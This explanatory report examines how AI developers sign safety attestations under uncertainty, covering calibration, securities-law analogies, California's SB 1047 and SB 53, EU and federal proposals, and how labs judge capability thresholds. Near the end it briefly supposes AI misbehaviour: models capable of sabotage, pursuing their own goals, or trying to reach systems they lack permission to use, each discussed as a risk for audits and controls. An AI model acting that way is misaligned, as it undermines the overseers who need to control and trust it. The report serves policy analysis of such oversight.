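# Calibrated uncertainty in formal safety attestations by AI developers

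## What a signed safety statement claims

A safety attestation is a formal statement, signed by a named person or body, that makes a claim about an AI system or the conduct of the company that built it. Companies that build the most capable AI models increasingly have to sign or publish such statements, either by law or under their own policies. Signers usually have to answer yes or no, even though their evidence usually supports only a probability.

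In a hypothetical case, a company is about to release a new model, and its chief safety officer has to sign a form with the statement "This model does not pose unacceptable risk." A team has spent six weeks testing whether the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The model failed most of the tests and passed a few, and it might do better with prompts that nobody tried. The team is 90% confident that the model is too weak to give serious help. The form only lets the officer tick yes or no. Ticking yes would leave the team's 10% doubt off the record, but if she ticks no, she may be rejecting a model that is probably harmless.

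### Models, frameworks and safety cases

Frontier models are general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. The same model can write code, tutor a student and answer questions about viruses, so no developer can test every use.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and managing severe risks from its models. By late 2024, sixteen companies had promised to publish one, and four (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic) had done so, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). These frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards. The officer's team was trying to "rule out" a threshold, which means concluding from evidence that a model has not reached it.

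A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since brought it into their frameworks. A safety case has to state its objective, its arguments, its evidence and the conditions under which it holds, and it starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe. Buhl and colleagues expected most safety cases for early frontier models to argue inability, meaning that the model could not cause serious harm even if someone tried to make it do so.

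Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers start building their safety cases too late. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of its safety case. AI developers mostly argue, at the point of release, that they looked for problems and found none. Safety engineers call the worst outcome "paper safety", meaning a document that rubber-stamps a decision. The objection also applies to attestations, because the officer's signature adds accountability to the underlying safety case but no evidence.

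### Four things a signature can cover

Standards bodies use "attestation" more narrowly. The international vocabulary for testing and certification defines it as a statement that something has demonstrably fulfilled *specified requirements*. The European data project Gaia-X reproduces this definition in its glossary entry *Attestation*. A company that vouches for itself issues a declaration, and an outside body issues a certification. Neither is a legal guarantee on its own. The officer's form fits this definition poorly, because "not unacceptable" doesn't specify a requirement.

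Her signature could cover four different sorts of thing.

| What the signature covers | Example | What would show the signer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | "We ran these twelve tests on this version of the model." | A log with only eleven tests in it |
| Conduct | "We followed our safety framework." | A required step that the company skipped |
| A judgement | "The risk is low." | Often nothing that anyone can observe |
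| A promise | "We will repeat the tests after every major update." | An update without new tests |

The officer can fairly answer yes or no to questions about facts and conduct, because both concern past events that leave records. She can check those records before she signs, and an outsider can check them afterwards. But if the framework requires "sufficient safeguards" rather than specific tests before release, "we followed our framework" is partly a judgement that the safeguards were sufficient.

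Developers cannot settle a judgement about risk by checking a log, even when its terms are exact. In a sample safety case, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a probability of at least one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Even if a model exceeded that limit a thousandfold, the chance of ten years without such an event would be about 99.9%, so a decade without one would provide almost no evidence about whether the model met the limit. Developers have to rely on indirect evidence from capability tests, expert opinion and reasoning about how an attack might go. A statement that only answers "yes" omits how strongly that evidence supports the judgement.

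The philosopher J. L. Austin put promising in a separate class of speech from stating, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* entry explains. When a company signs the promise "we will repeat the tests", it can be sincere or insincere, but whether it keeps its word becomes clear only later. A yes-or-no format suits a promise well enough, since the company either commits itself or does not.

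When one signature covers all of these at once, a page of accurate facts about testing can make the one sentence about risk at the bottom seem equally certain. Buhl and colleagues guard against this by insisting that a safety case argue for an outcome. "We tested the system with the best available techniques" describes a process, and someone still has to explain why that process makes the system safe enough.

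American securities law draws a similar line between fact and judgement. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), in which a pharmacy company had told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. The Court imagined a chief executive who says her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a rival had launched a sharper set a month earlier, she has made a false statement of fact, even if she hadn't heard of it. If she says "I believe" they have the highest resolution, her statement is true as long as she does believe it.

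An opinion still commits the speaker to some facts. She must actually hold it, and readers of a formal document may assume that she made a proper inquiry. A company that says "we believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer may mislead investors. It need not disclose every dissent, however. If six senior colleagues approved the statement and one junior lawyer had doubts, leaving out those doubts would not make it misleading. The ruling concerns documents for selling securities and applies to AI attestations only by analogy. By that analogy, an officer who writes "I judge the risk to be low" claims at least that she thinks so and that she has the sort of basis a reader would expect, and either claim can be false.

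### Calibration

If a signer expresses judgements with degrees of confidence, readers need some way to tell whether those degrees are reliable. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and outcomes. About 90% of the statements a calibrated person makes with 90% confidence prove true. The following example compares two forecasters over ten invented days of weather.

| Day | Forecaster A: chance of rain | Forecaster B: chance of rain | Did it rain? |
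|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | Yes |
| 2 | 20% | 50% | No |
| 3 | 80% | 50% | Yes |
| 4 | 20% | 50% | No |
| 5 | 20% | 50% | Yes |
| 6 | 80% | 50% | No |
| 7 | 80% | 50% | Yes |
| 8 | 20% | 50% | No |
| 9 | 80% | 50% | Yes |
| 10 | 20% | 50% | No |

Forecasts can be calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, without helping readers tell one case from another. Suppose it rains on five of ten days. Forecaster A says 80% on five days, four of which are rainy, and 20% on the other five, one of which is rainy. Forecaster B says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only A's forecasts show which days are more likely to be rainy. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, checked almost 13 million American rain forecasts against the weather that followed, and they call the quality B lacks sharpness.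 Similarly, a safety officer who wrote "90%" under every model, whatever the tests showed, might have an excellent record but tell her readers nothing about any particular model.

Judging calibration also takes a long record. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) quotes Britain's Met Office, which used to explain that a dry day does not make an 80% forecast of rain wrong, because such forecasts have to be tested over many days. The paper's oldest example is a 1920 table of 123 rain forecasts. Only 15 of them gave a chance of rain between 40% and 49%, and rain followed 8 of those 15, or 53%. Luck could easily produce that gap, so it does not show that the forecaster guessed low. A developer that signs a few attestations a year will take a long time to collect even 15 comparable ones.

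### Claim and confidence

A signer's claim may itself be a probability, which is often confused with the signer's confidence in the claim. For example, a forecaster says that the chance of rain tomorrow is 20%. She sorts days into types by pressure and wind, and her records show that when she puts a day in the 20% type, the type is correct 95% of the time. The 20% is her *claim* about tomorrow's weather, and the 95% is her *confidence* in that claim, based on how reliably she recognises such days.

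Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, use a similar weather analogy and conclude that a developer can make a very strong claim, such as "this system poses no cyber risk", with lower confidence. Or it can claim with higher confidence that the probability of damage above a stated sum is no more than a stated percentage. Either can be honest, but a reader cannot tell whether an unlabelled "95%" is part of the claim or the developer's confidence in it.

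The officer's team is 90% confident that the model cannot give serious help with a biological weapon, but the statement she has to sign is that the model "does not pose unacceptable risk". The remaining 10% chance that the model can help is part of that risk. Whether the risk is acceptable also depends on how many people would try to use the model this way and on what other safeguards could stop them, and her team tested neither. She could honestly sign a statement of her team's 90% confidence, but that confidence doesn't give her grounds to sign the one on the form.

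A single figure can also mix chance in the system's behaviour with the signer's ignorance. *On Individual Risk* (2014) gives the example of weather that strictly alternates between wet and dry days. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated, but the uncertainty comes entirely from the forecaster's ignorance. AI models involve both kinds of uncertainty. Developers usually let a model choose its words partly at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request 95 times and comply 5 times. More testing measures the compliance rate more precisely but doesn't lower it. An untried prompt that would unlock the dangerous ability altogether either exists or doesn't, so doubt about it is ignorance, which more testing can reduce.

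A 5% figure can describe two kinds of risk, which call for different responses. If one attempt in twenty succeeds, harm is likely to show up early and in proportion to use, so the company has some chance to notice and react. If there is a 5% chance that the safeguards have an undiscovered flaw, then most likely nothing happens, but if the flaw exists, everyone who learns to exploit it succeeds. An attestation that gives a probability should specify which kind it is.

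### Why forms ask for yes or no

Given all this, a form with two boxes can look like plain carelessness. There are decent reasons for it.

The most obvious reason for a yes-or-no statement is that the company must either release the model or hold it back. How probable safety must be to justify a yes depends on how bad each mistake would be. Silva Filho and colleagues give the standard rule: if a wrong yes is four times as bad as a wrong no, yes is the better answer only when its probability of being right is above 80%. If releasing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as holding back a harmless one, the threshold is 99%, so an officer who is 90% confident that the model is safe should answer no. Two people with identical evidence can therefore tick different boxes, and the form will not show that they disagree only about how bad each mistake would be.

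Testing laboratories have long faced this problem because every measurement has some error and customers still want a pass or a fail. Under the 2019 *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* from ILAC, the global association of bodies that accredit laboratories, the laboratory and customer should agree beforehand on a rule for turning an uncertain measurement into a verdict. Under the simplest rule, an item that measures exactly at the limit passes, although the chance that it breaks the limit may be as high as 50%. A stricter rule moves the pass mark inside the limit by a safety margin, called a guard band. Some rules allow four verdicts: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. A pass-or-fail answer is honest here because the reader can look up the rule behind it. Carmakers and aircraft software developers can also use standards that fix how much assurance a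 given level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues found no such standard for frontier AI in early 2025, which left each developer to decide for itself how much assurance was enough.

Courts and regulators, by contrast, need a statement that could prove false. The American philosopher Charles Peirce held that to assert something is to accept penalties if it proves untrue, so someone who signs a statement that nothing could contradict risks no penalty. In *Omnicare*, the U.S. Supreme Court worried about this, noting that words like "we believe" can go in front of nearly any conclusion. The worry is sound, but it applies more to vague statements than to probabilistic ones. If a developer signs "We are 90% confident, on the basis of these twelve tests," a court can check the twelve tests, and later readers can compare the 90% with the signer's record.

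Many readers want to be told whether the system is safe. The executives who decide on a release may have little technical background, as Barrett and colleagues point out, and a page of qualifications may leave them no better able to decide. Bickel and colleagues report that The Weather Channel artificially avoided forecasts of 50%, perhaps because viewers hear even odds as no forecast at all. Readers are right to want something they can act on, but leaving out the uncertainty has a drawback. The meteorologist Murphy, whom Brown quotes in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, thought that in weather forecasting this omission generally reduced quality and value more than any other practice.

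How certain someone must be to give a flat answer also depends on who will rely on it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a host defrosts a curry and remembers, without being quite sure, making it for a vegan dinner. That memory may be enough to tell a guest who mildly dislikes cheese, "There is no cheese in this curry," but it is not enough to tell a guest with a deadly allergy to lactose. Readers of an attestation about biological weapons are much closer to the allergic guest. If the officer answers yes with only the certainty needed for an ordinary product claim, those readers will be relying on more than the officer knows.

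## What AI developers must state, and who signs

In early 2024, a draft California bill, SB 1047, would have required a form much like the officer's, and anyone who lied on it could have been charged with perjury. Its author later softened the bill, but the governor still vetoed it. The law California passed a year later, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, does not require a signature. It requires a company to publish its own safety framework and test results, and the state can fine the company for false or misleading statements. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would bring signatures back, but from outside auditors. In September 2026, the leaders of six AI companies signed an accord with the White House, but it carries no penalty.

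| Rule and status | What someone must state | Who signs | When a false statement is a breach | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 draft (governor vetoed a later version) | That the developer can reasonably exclude a hazardous capability; each year, that it complied with its duties | The developer; the chief technology officer for the yearly certification | For perjury, only if the signer knew it was false | Criminal penalties for perjury; civil penalties of 10% of the model's development cost, then 30% |
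| SB 53 (in force) | Safety framework, risk assessments and their results | No named person | If materially false or misleading, unless made in good faith and reasonable | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | Why the model's risks are acceptable | The company | If intentional or negligent | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text: developers (proposed) | Risk assessments and their results | The company | If the developer knew it was inaccurate or gave a false impression | $1 million per violation per day |
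| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text: outside verifiers (proposed) | Whether the developer controls catastrophic risk adequately | The verifier's lead partner | If the verifier knew of a material misrepresentation or omission | Loss of licence |
| White House accord (voluntary) | A promise of internal controls, outside audits and board review | Company leaders | No legal breach | None |

### SB 1047 and the threat of perjury

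The March 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and others that could match them. Before training such a model, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the draft, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), this meant that the developer could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability. A hazardous capability was one that made certain disasters much easier to cause, such as a mass-casualty attack with a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. A developer that made the determination had to certify it under penalty of perjury and explain its basis to a new state agency.

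This is harder to sign than the officer's form. Before training, when there was no model to test, the developer also had to rule out the model coming close to such a capability and allow for changes that outside experts might make to it later. The officer's team had six weeks with a finished model and still reached only 90% confidence.

A developer that could not exclude a hazardous capability could still train the model, however, if it first put safeguards in place, including protection against theft and a way to shut the model down. It could then test the finished model and seek the determination again. If an unreasonable risk of serious harm remained, the developer could neither start training nor release the model widely. As long as a model had no determination, the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a yearly certification, also under penalty of perjury, that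 the company had complied with these duties.

The draft therefore contained two quite different attestations. The determination was a judgement about what a model could do, and the developer had little evidence to base it on. The yearly certification mostly concerned the company's own conduct.

A developer that made a good-faith error in its determination still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. This protection did not cover unreasonable determinations. The time limit looks too short, since many errors about a model's abilities would be discovered only after months of public use.

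Opponents of the bill concentrated on the word "perjury". Y Combinator, a company that funds start-ups, promoted the idea that software developers could go to jail just for failing to foresee how someone might misuse their product. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that a perjury conviction in California requires a person to state as true something they know to be false. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, likewise said that good-faith mistakes and wrong predictions about a model are not perjury. Prosecutors also seldom bring perjury charges and win even fewer, because intent is hard to prove. Brookings reported a more serious worry that an ambitious prosecutor might use the clause against a company for other reasons.

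The reply works for honest mistakes but less well for the officer's actual problem, which is honest doubt. She knows that she is 90% confident, and she has to decide whether that is enough to "reasonably exclude" the capability. Signing is a lie only if she thinks it is not enough, whether or not the model later proves dangerous. The draft gave no figure for how sure a developer had to be, so two honest officers with the same evidence could reach different decisions. The chance of jail was probably small for both, but a reader of the signed certificate would have had to search the stated basis to learn how sure either of them was.

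Critics also complained that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that every possible use of a model is safe, which a group of Caltech researchers called virtually impossible. By the time the researchers wrote, the bill required "reasonable assurance". Brookings points out that the text explicitly distinguished this from full and even practical certainty.

The bill author's amendments of August 2024 met both complaints. Calvin, counsel for one of the bill's sponsors, explains them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments removed the penalty of perjury and renamed the certifications "statements of compliance", so lying in one would instead fall under California's existing law on false documents submitted to public agencies. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. They also limited civil penalties to violations that caused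 harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a change that Brookings says Anthropic had requested.

The switch from reasonable assurance to reasonable care changed what a developer would be vouching for. Reasonable assurance is a degree of confidence about the model, while reasonable care means that the developer did what a reasonable person would have done in its place. A developer that runs every test a careful company would run, and gets ambiguous results, has taken care over its testing without giving anyone much assurance. Calvin defends the new wording because models can behave in unexpected ways and no developer can foresee every harm. Brookings thought the likely result was less rigour in safety and more legal certainty, because courts have applied reasonable care for hundreds of years and have much less experience with reasonable assurance as a legal duty. That seems right. A statement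 of care is easier to check than a statement of assurance, but it gives readers less information about the model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the amended bill on 29 September 2024.

### SB 53: reports without a signer

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. SB 53 builds on that report. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025). It keeps the 10²⁶ figure and puts the heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

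A large developer must publish and comply with a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it defines its capability thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them. When it releases a new or substantially changed model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. Any developer of a frontier model, large or not, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it.

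The reporting duties do not require anyone to declare a model safe, or any named person to sign the reports. The law also sets no threshold for how safe a model must be. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This definition gives figures for the size of the harm but not its probability, so a developer that writes "this model poses no catastrophic risk" has to decide for itself how unlikely such harm must be before the risk stops being material.

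A company's own framework reintroduces yes-or-no statements. If, under its framework, a company will not release a model above some threshold without stronger safeguards, then before release it must either rule out that the model exceeds the threshold or add the safeguards, and it cannot publicly misstate which it did.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must hold. This is similar to *Omnicare*, where a speaker had to hold the stated opinion and readers could assume a proper inquiry supported it.

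Suppose the officer's company reports that its model "cannot give serious help" with a biological weapon, and this turns out to be false. If the company believed the statement and had run six weeks of suitable tests, the exception would probably apply. If it believed the statement but had run no tests, its belief was sincere but unreasonable, so the exception would not apply. The exception also would not apply if the tests seemed adequate but the people responsible privately thought the tests had missed something.

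The officer's own situation is harder to classify, because she is 90% confident but the report contains an unqualified "cannot". A court would have to decide whether leaving out her 10% doubt was reasonable. Even if the model is harmless, a plaintiff could argue that the wording was misleading about the strength of the evidence. SB 53 doesn't settle this question, but a cautious company could avoid it by publishing the 90% figure.

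The good-faith exception was added late, in a batch of changes that narrowed the bill to answer its opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The same changes dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company large enough to face the full set of duties, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The 2024 draft of SB 1047 had instead tied penalties to development costs. For a model that cost $100 million to develop, excluding labour, the penalty could have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. SB 53 is stricter in one respect than SB 1047 was after its August amendments, because the state can seek a penalty for a false statement before anyone is harmed.

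California has already sued one developer, OpenAI, over safety. In August 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation into an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in late September he served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He filed the lawsuit in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Associated Press' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the case as partly about deceptive safety claims.

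No court has yet ruled on these allegations. The important word for signers is "knowingly", because a developer that knew its safeguards were inadequate and told the public otherwise could not plead good faith under SB 53 or any similar rule. Public nuisance, a much older kind of claim than anything in SB 53, does not depend on a false statement, so careful wording in a safety report gives a company little protection against it.

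### New York, Illinois and the European Union

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's approach as one in which companies design their own risk management and publish the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. The report credits the state's SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. If a large developer makes false statements or fails to file required reports, New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois has its own law, SB 315. A developer that operates nationally will have to keep its statements consistent across all three states, because if it tones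 down a claim for one regulator, that claim will be easy to compare with what it told another.

The European Union asks more directly for the reasoning behind a release. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. For each of the most capable models, a signatory must send the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report. In it, the company must explain in detail why the model's systemic risks (the Act's term for severe, large-scale harms) are acceptable. It must also describe the safety margins it built into that conclusion and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

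The company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could accept quite different levels. Still, the safety margin leaves room for error, like a testing laboratory's guard band. Readers can also use the list of conditions to see when a justification lapses. For example, a justification that assumes nobody outside the company can retrain the model lapses once the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves.

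Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that break the AI Act's rules "intentionally or negligently". A provider can therefore be fined for a careless error as well as for a lie. This standard is closer to SB 53, under which an honest but unreasonable statement is also a breach, than to the perjury clause of SB 1047.

### The federal bills

The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act has more elaborate signature requirements. It would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to report on whether they had substantially complied with their own safety frameworks. The lead auditor would sign to certify the results. The certification would be about the company's conduct, and the auditor would have the right to see its records and interview its staff.

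"Very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also each have to retain a verifier. This outside organisation, licensed by the Department of Commerce, would assess whether the company controlled catastrophic risk well enough and report at least every six months. The verifier's lead partner or an equivalent official would sign to certify that the report was accurate and left out nothing material, that the verifier was qualified and had no conflicts of interest, and that the assessment followed the regulations.

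In that certification, the lead partner vouches for the quality of the report, not the safety of the developer. The judgement about risk stays in the body of the report. If the verifier recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to describe its response. The verifier then has a week to deliver a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate, which the bill treats as a "professional judgment". Separating judgements from factual claims is sensible because it keeps readers from assuming that both are equally certain. But neither document has to state how confident the verifier is. The closest requirement is to describe anything that limited the assessment, such as records that the company would not hand over.

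The verifier must also apply an unusual test. Under the July text, a developer controls catastrophic risk acceptably if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The test sets no fixed limit on risk, unlike the sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues, which uses a limit of one in ten million per year. A model that promised enormous medical benefits could pass with a higher chance of disaster than a model that wrote advertising copy. To apply the test honestly, a verifier would need estimates of both benefits and risks, and the benefits may be as hard to estimate as the risks.

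Under the bill, if the verifier concludes from new information that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must file a supplementary report within seven days of reaching that conclusion.

The July text is more lenient about false statements than California's SB 53. It forbids a developer to "knowingly" include an inaccurate statement or convey a false impression in the report that accompanies a new model, so an honest but careless error there would break only California's law. The text also copies California's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but this adds little because a developer that knowingly misstates something can hardly claim good faith. The rule is stricter for what a very large developer tells the Department of Commerce after an assessment. Any material misrepresentation or omission is a breach, and the text does not mention whether the developer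 must know of it.

The penalties could also add up faster, because each day that a violation continues counts as a new one. A false report that stayed online for 30 days could in principle cost $30 million. A verifier that knowingly misrepresented something material would risk its licence, though the bill would shield it from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

The July text would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the kind of state law this covered. By December, Trahan had a revised version. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would leave stronger state laws in place and set no binding federal safety standards.

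Transformer describes two rival proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. A developer's statement would become evidence in an application, and an official would make the final decision. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. A developer could therefore be liable for some harms even if its statements had been careful. None of the three proposals is law.

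### The White House accord

While Congress debates, the largest AI developers have signed an accord with President Donald Trump. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. The accord is titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether those controls worked, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility that these steps will later become law.

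The original accord had no dates. The companies agreed to some on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls on its models |
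| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The order of these dates makes an early audit difficult. Companies will hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the auditors to check against. The board committees are supposed to meet by the day the standards are due, so the first committees may have little to review beyond plans. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

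The auditor's task has also changed. In September the auditor was to assess whether a company's controls were working. Under the December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor can test a control by checking whether it operated as designed, for example whether an alarm went off when a model tried to reach a system it had no permission to use. To monitor the safety of the model itself, the auditor must judge risk, with all the uncertainty that the officer faced. Before anyone signs an audit report under the accord, the companies and their auditors will have to agree whether it covers the controls or the model's safety.

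## How laboratories decide that a capability threshold has been crossed

Many of the statements that these laws call for depend on the developer's own finding about whether a model has reached a capability threshold in the developer's safety framework. The developer can conclude that the model has the capability, that the model lacks it, or that the evidence is too weak to show either. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the top level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. Twenty-five days later, it announced that Astra had reached that level.

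### What each finding triggers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels for each type of risk. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and a Critical model could open up new routes. In biology, a High model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. A Critical model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole production process without human help. OpenAI cannot release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model needs such safeguards during development too.

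Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes version 3.0 of the company's safety framework in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Each level is the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route. A model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional "expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm also depends on how many people would try, so tests of the model alone cannot settle whether it has reached this level.

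Anthropic has changed its rules the most. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to release a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise the model needed ASL-3, a stronger set of controls against theft and misuse. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough from the thresholds, it therefore had to treat the model as if it had crossed them.

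Anthropic loosened the link between findings and consequences when it rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. The July 2026 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists Anthropic's plans for each threshold beside more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that discusses whether it has crossed any thresholds, how much risk remains after safeguards, and whether the benefits justify that risk.

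| Framework | The model has the capability | The model lacks it | Neither can be shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Planned safeguards for that threshold; analysis in a Risk Report | No extra safeguards for that threshold | The Risk Report still has to assess the remaining risk |
| OpenAI, version 2 | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | No extra safeguards for that threshold | In practice, OpenAI acts as if the model had the capability |
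| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Security and deployment safeguards; a halt if they are not ready | No extra safeguards for that threshold | Early-warning tests should raise an alert before a model reaches the level |

One of Anthropic's current thresholds covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy that it is "plausible" they could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Because the threshold requires only plausibility, Anthropic will usually have to say it has been crossed if it cannot rule out that ability. That statement is easier to sign than "this model could sabotage us", but it commits the signer to much less.

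### Who makes the decision

At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The company's leadership then makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is needed only if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models would pose much of the risk anyway. Anthropic must get an outside review if the Trust asks for one, or if the public report has significant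 redactions and covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, calls that threshold "a very high bar".

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine AI companies, found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. It also urged OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

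At OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who make the final judgment on the evidence are also responsible for the company's commercial results. One useful check at Anthropic is that at least 200 employees must receive the full Risk Report, so many people could notice a false statement in it. Anthropic's policy requires the two officials to give their reasoning and an overall assessment of risk, but not to state how confident they are in either.

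### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never used before. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's tests showed that the model knew more about such weapons than earlier models. The company concluded that it could no longer clearly rule the ability out, though it did not conclude that the model had it. Under its policy at the time, being unable to rule the ability out was enough to require the safeguards.

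The policy did not define "sufficiently far". Its first version, in 2023, had called for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had not been designed to establish this buffer and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It dropped the figure. After 2024, Anthropic's experts judged what margin was sufficient, and the margin had no published width, unlike a testing laboratory's guard band.

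By February 2026 the same difficulty also affected a threshold for AI research, defined as the ability to fully automate entry-level research work at an AI company. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 "does not cross this threshold", but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Those assessments included a survey of Anthropic's staff. Employees who use a model every day have relevant evidence, but they work for the company that wants to release it.

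Readers could not tell from this wording whether Anthropic was 95% sure or 65% sure. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to identify the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and to explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, so wrongly concluding that the model did not cross the threshold would have mattered less.

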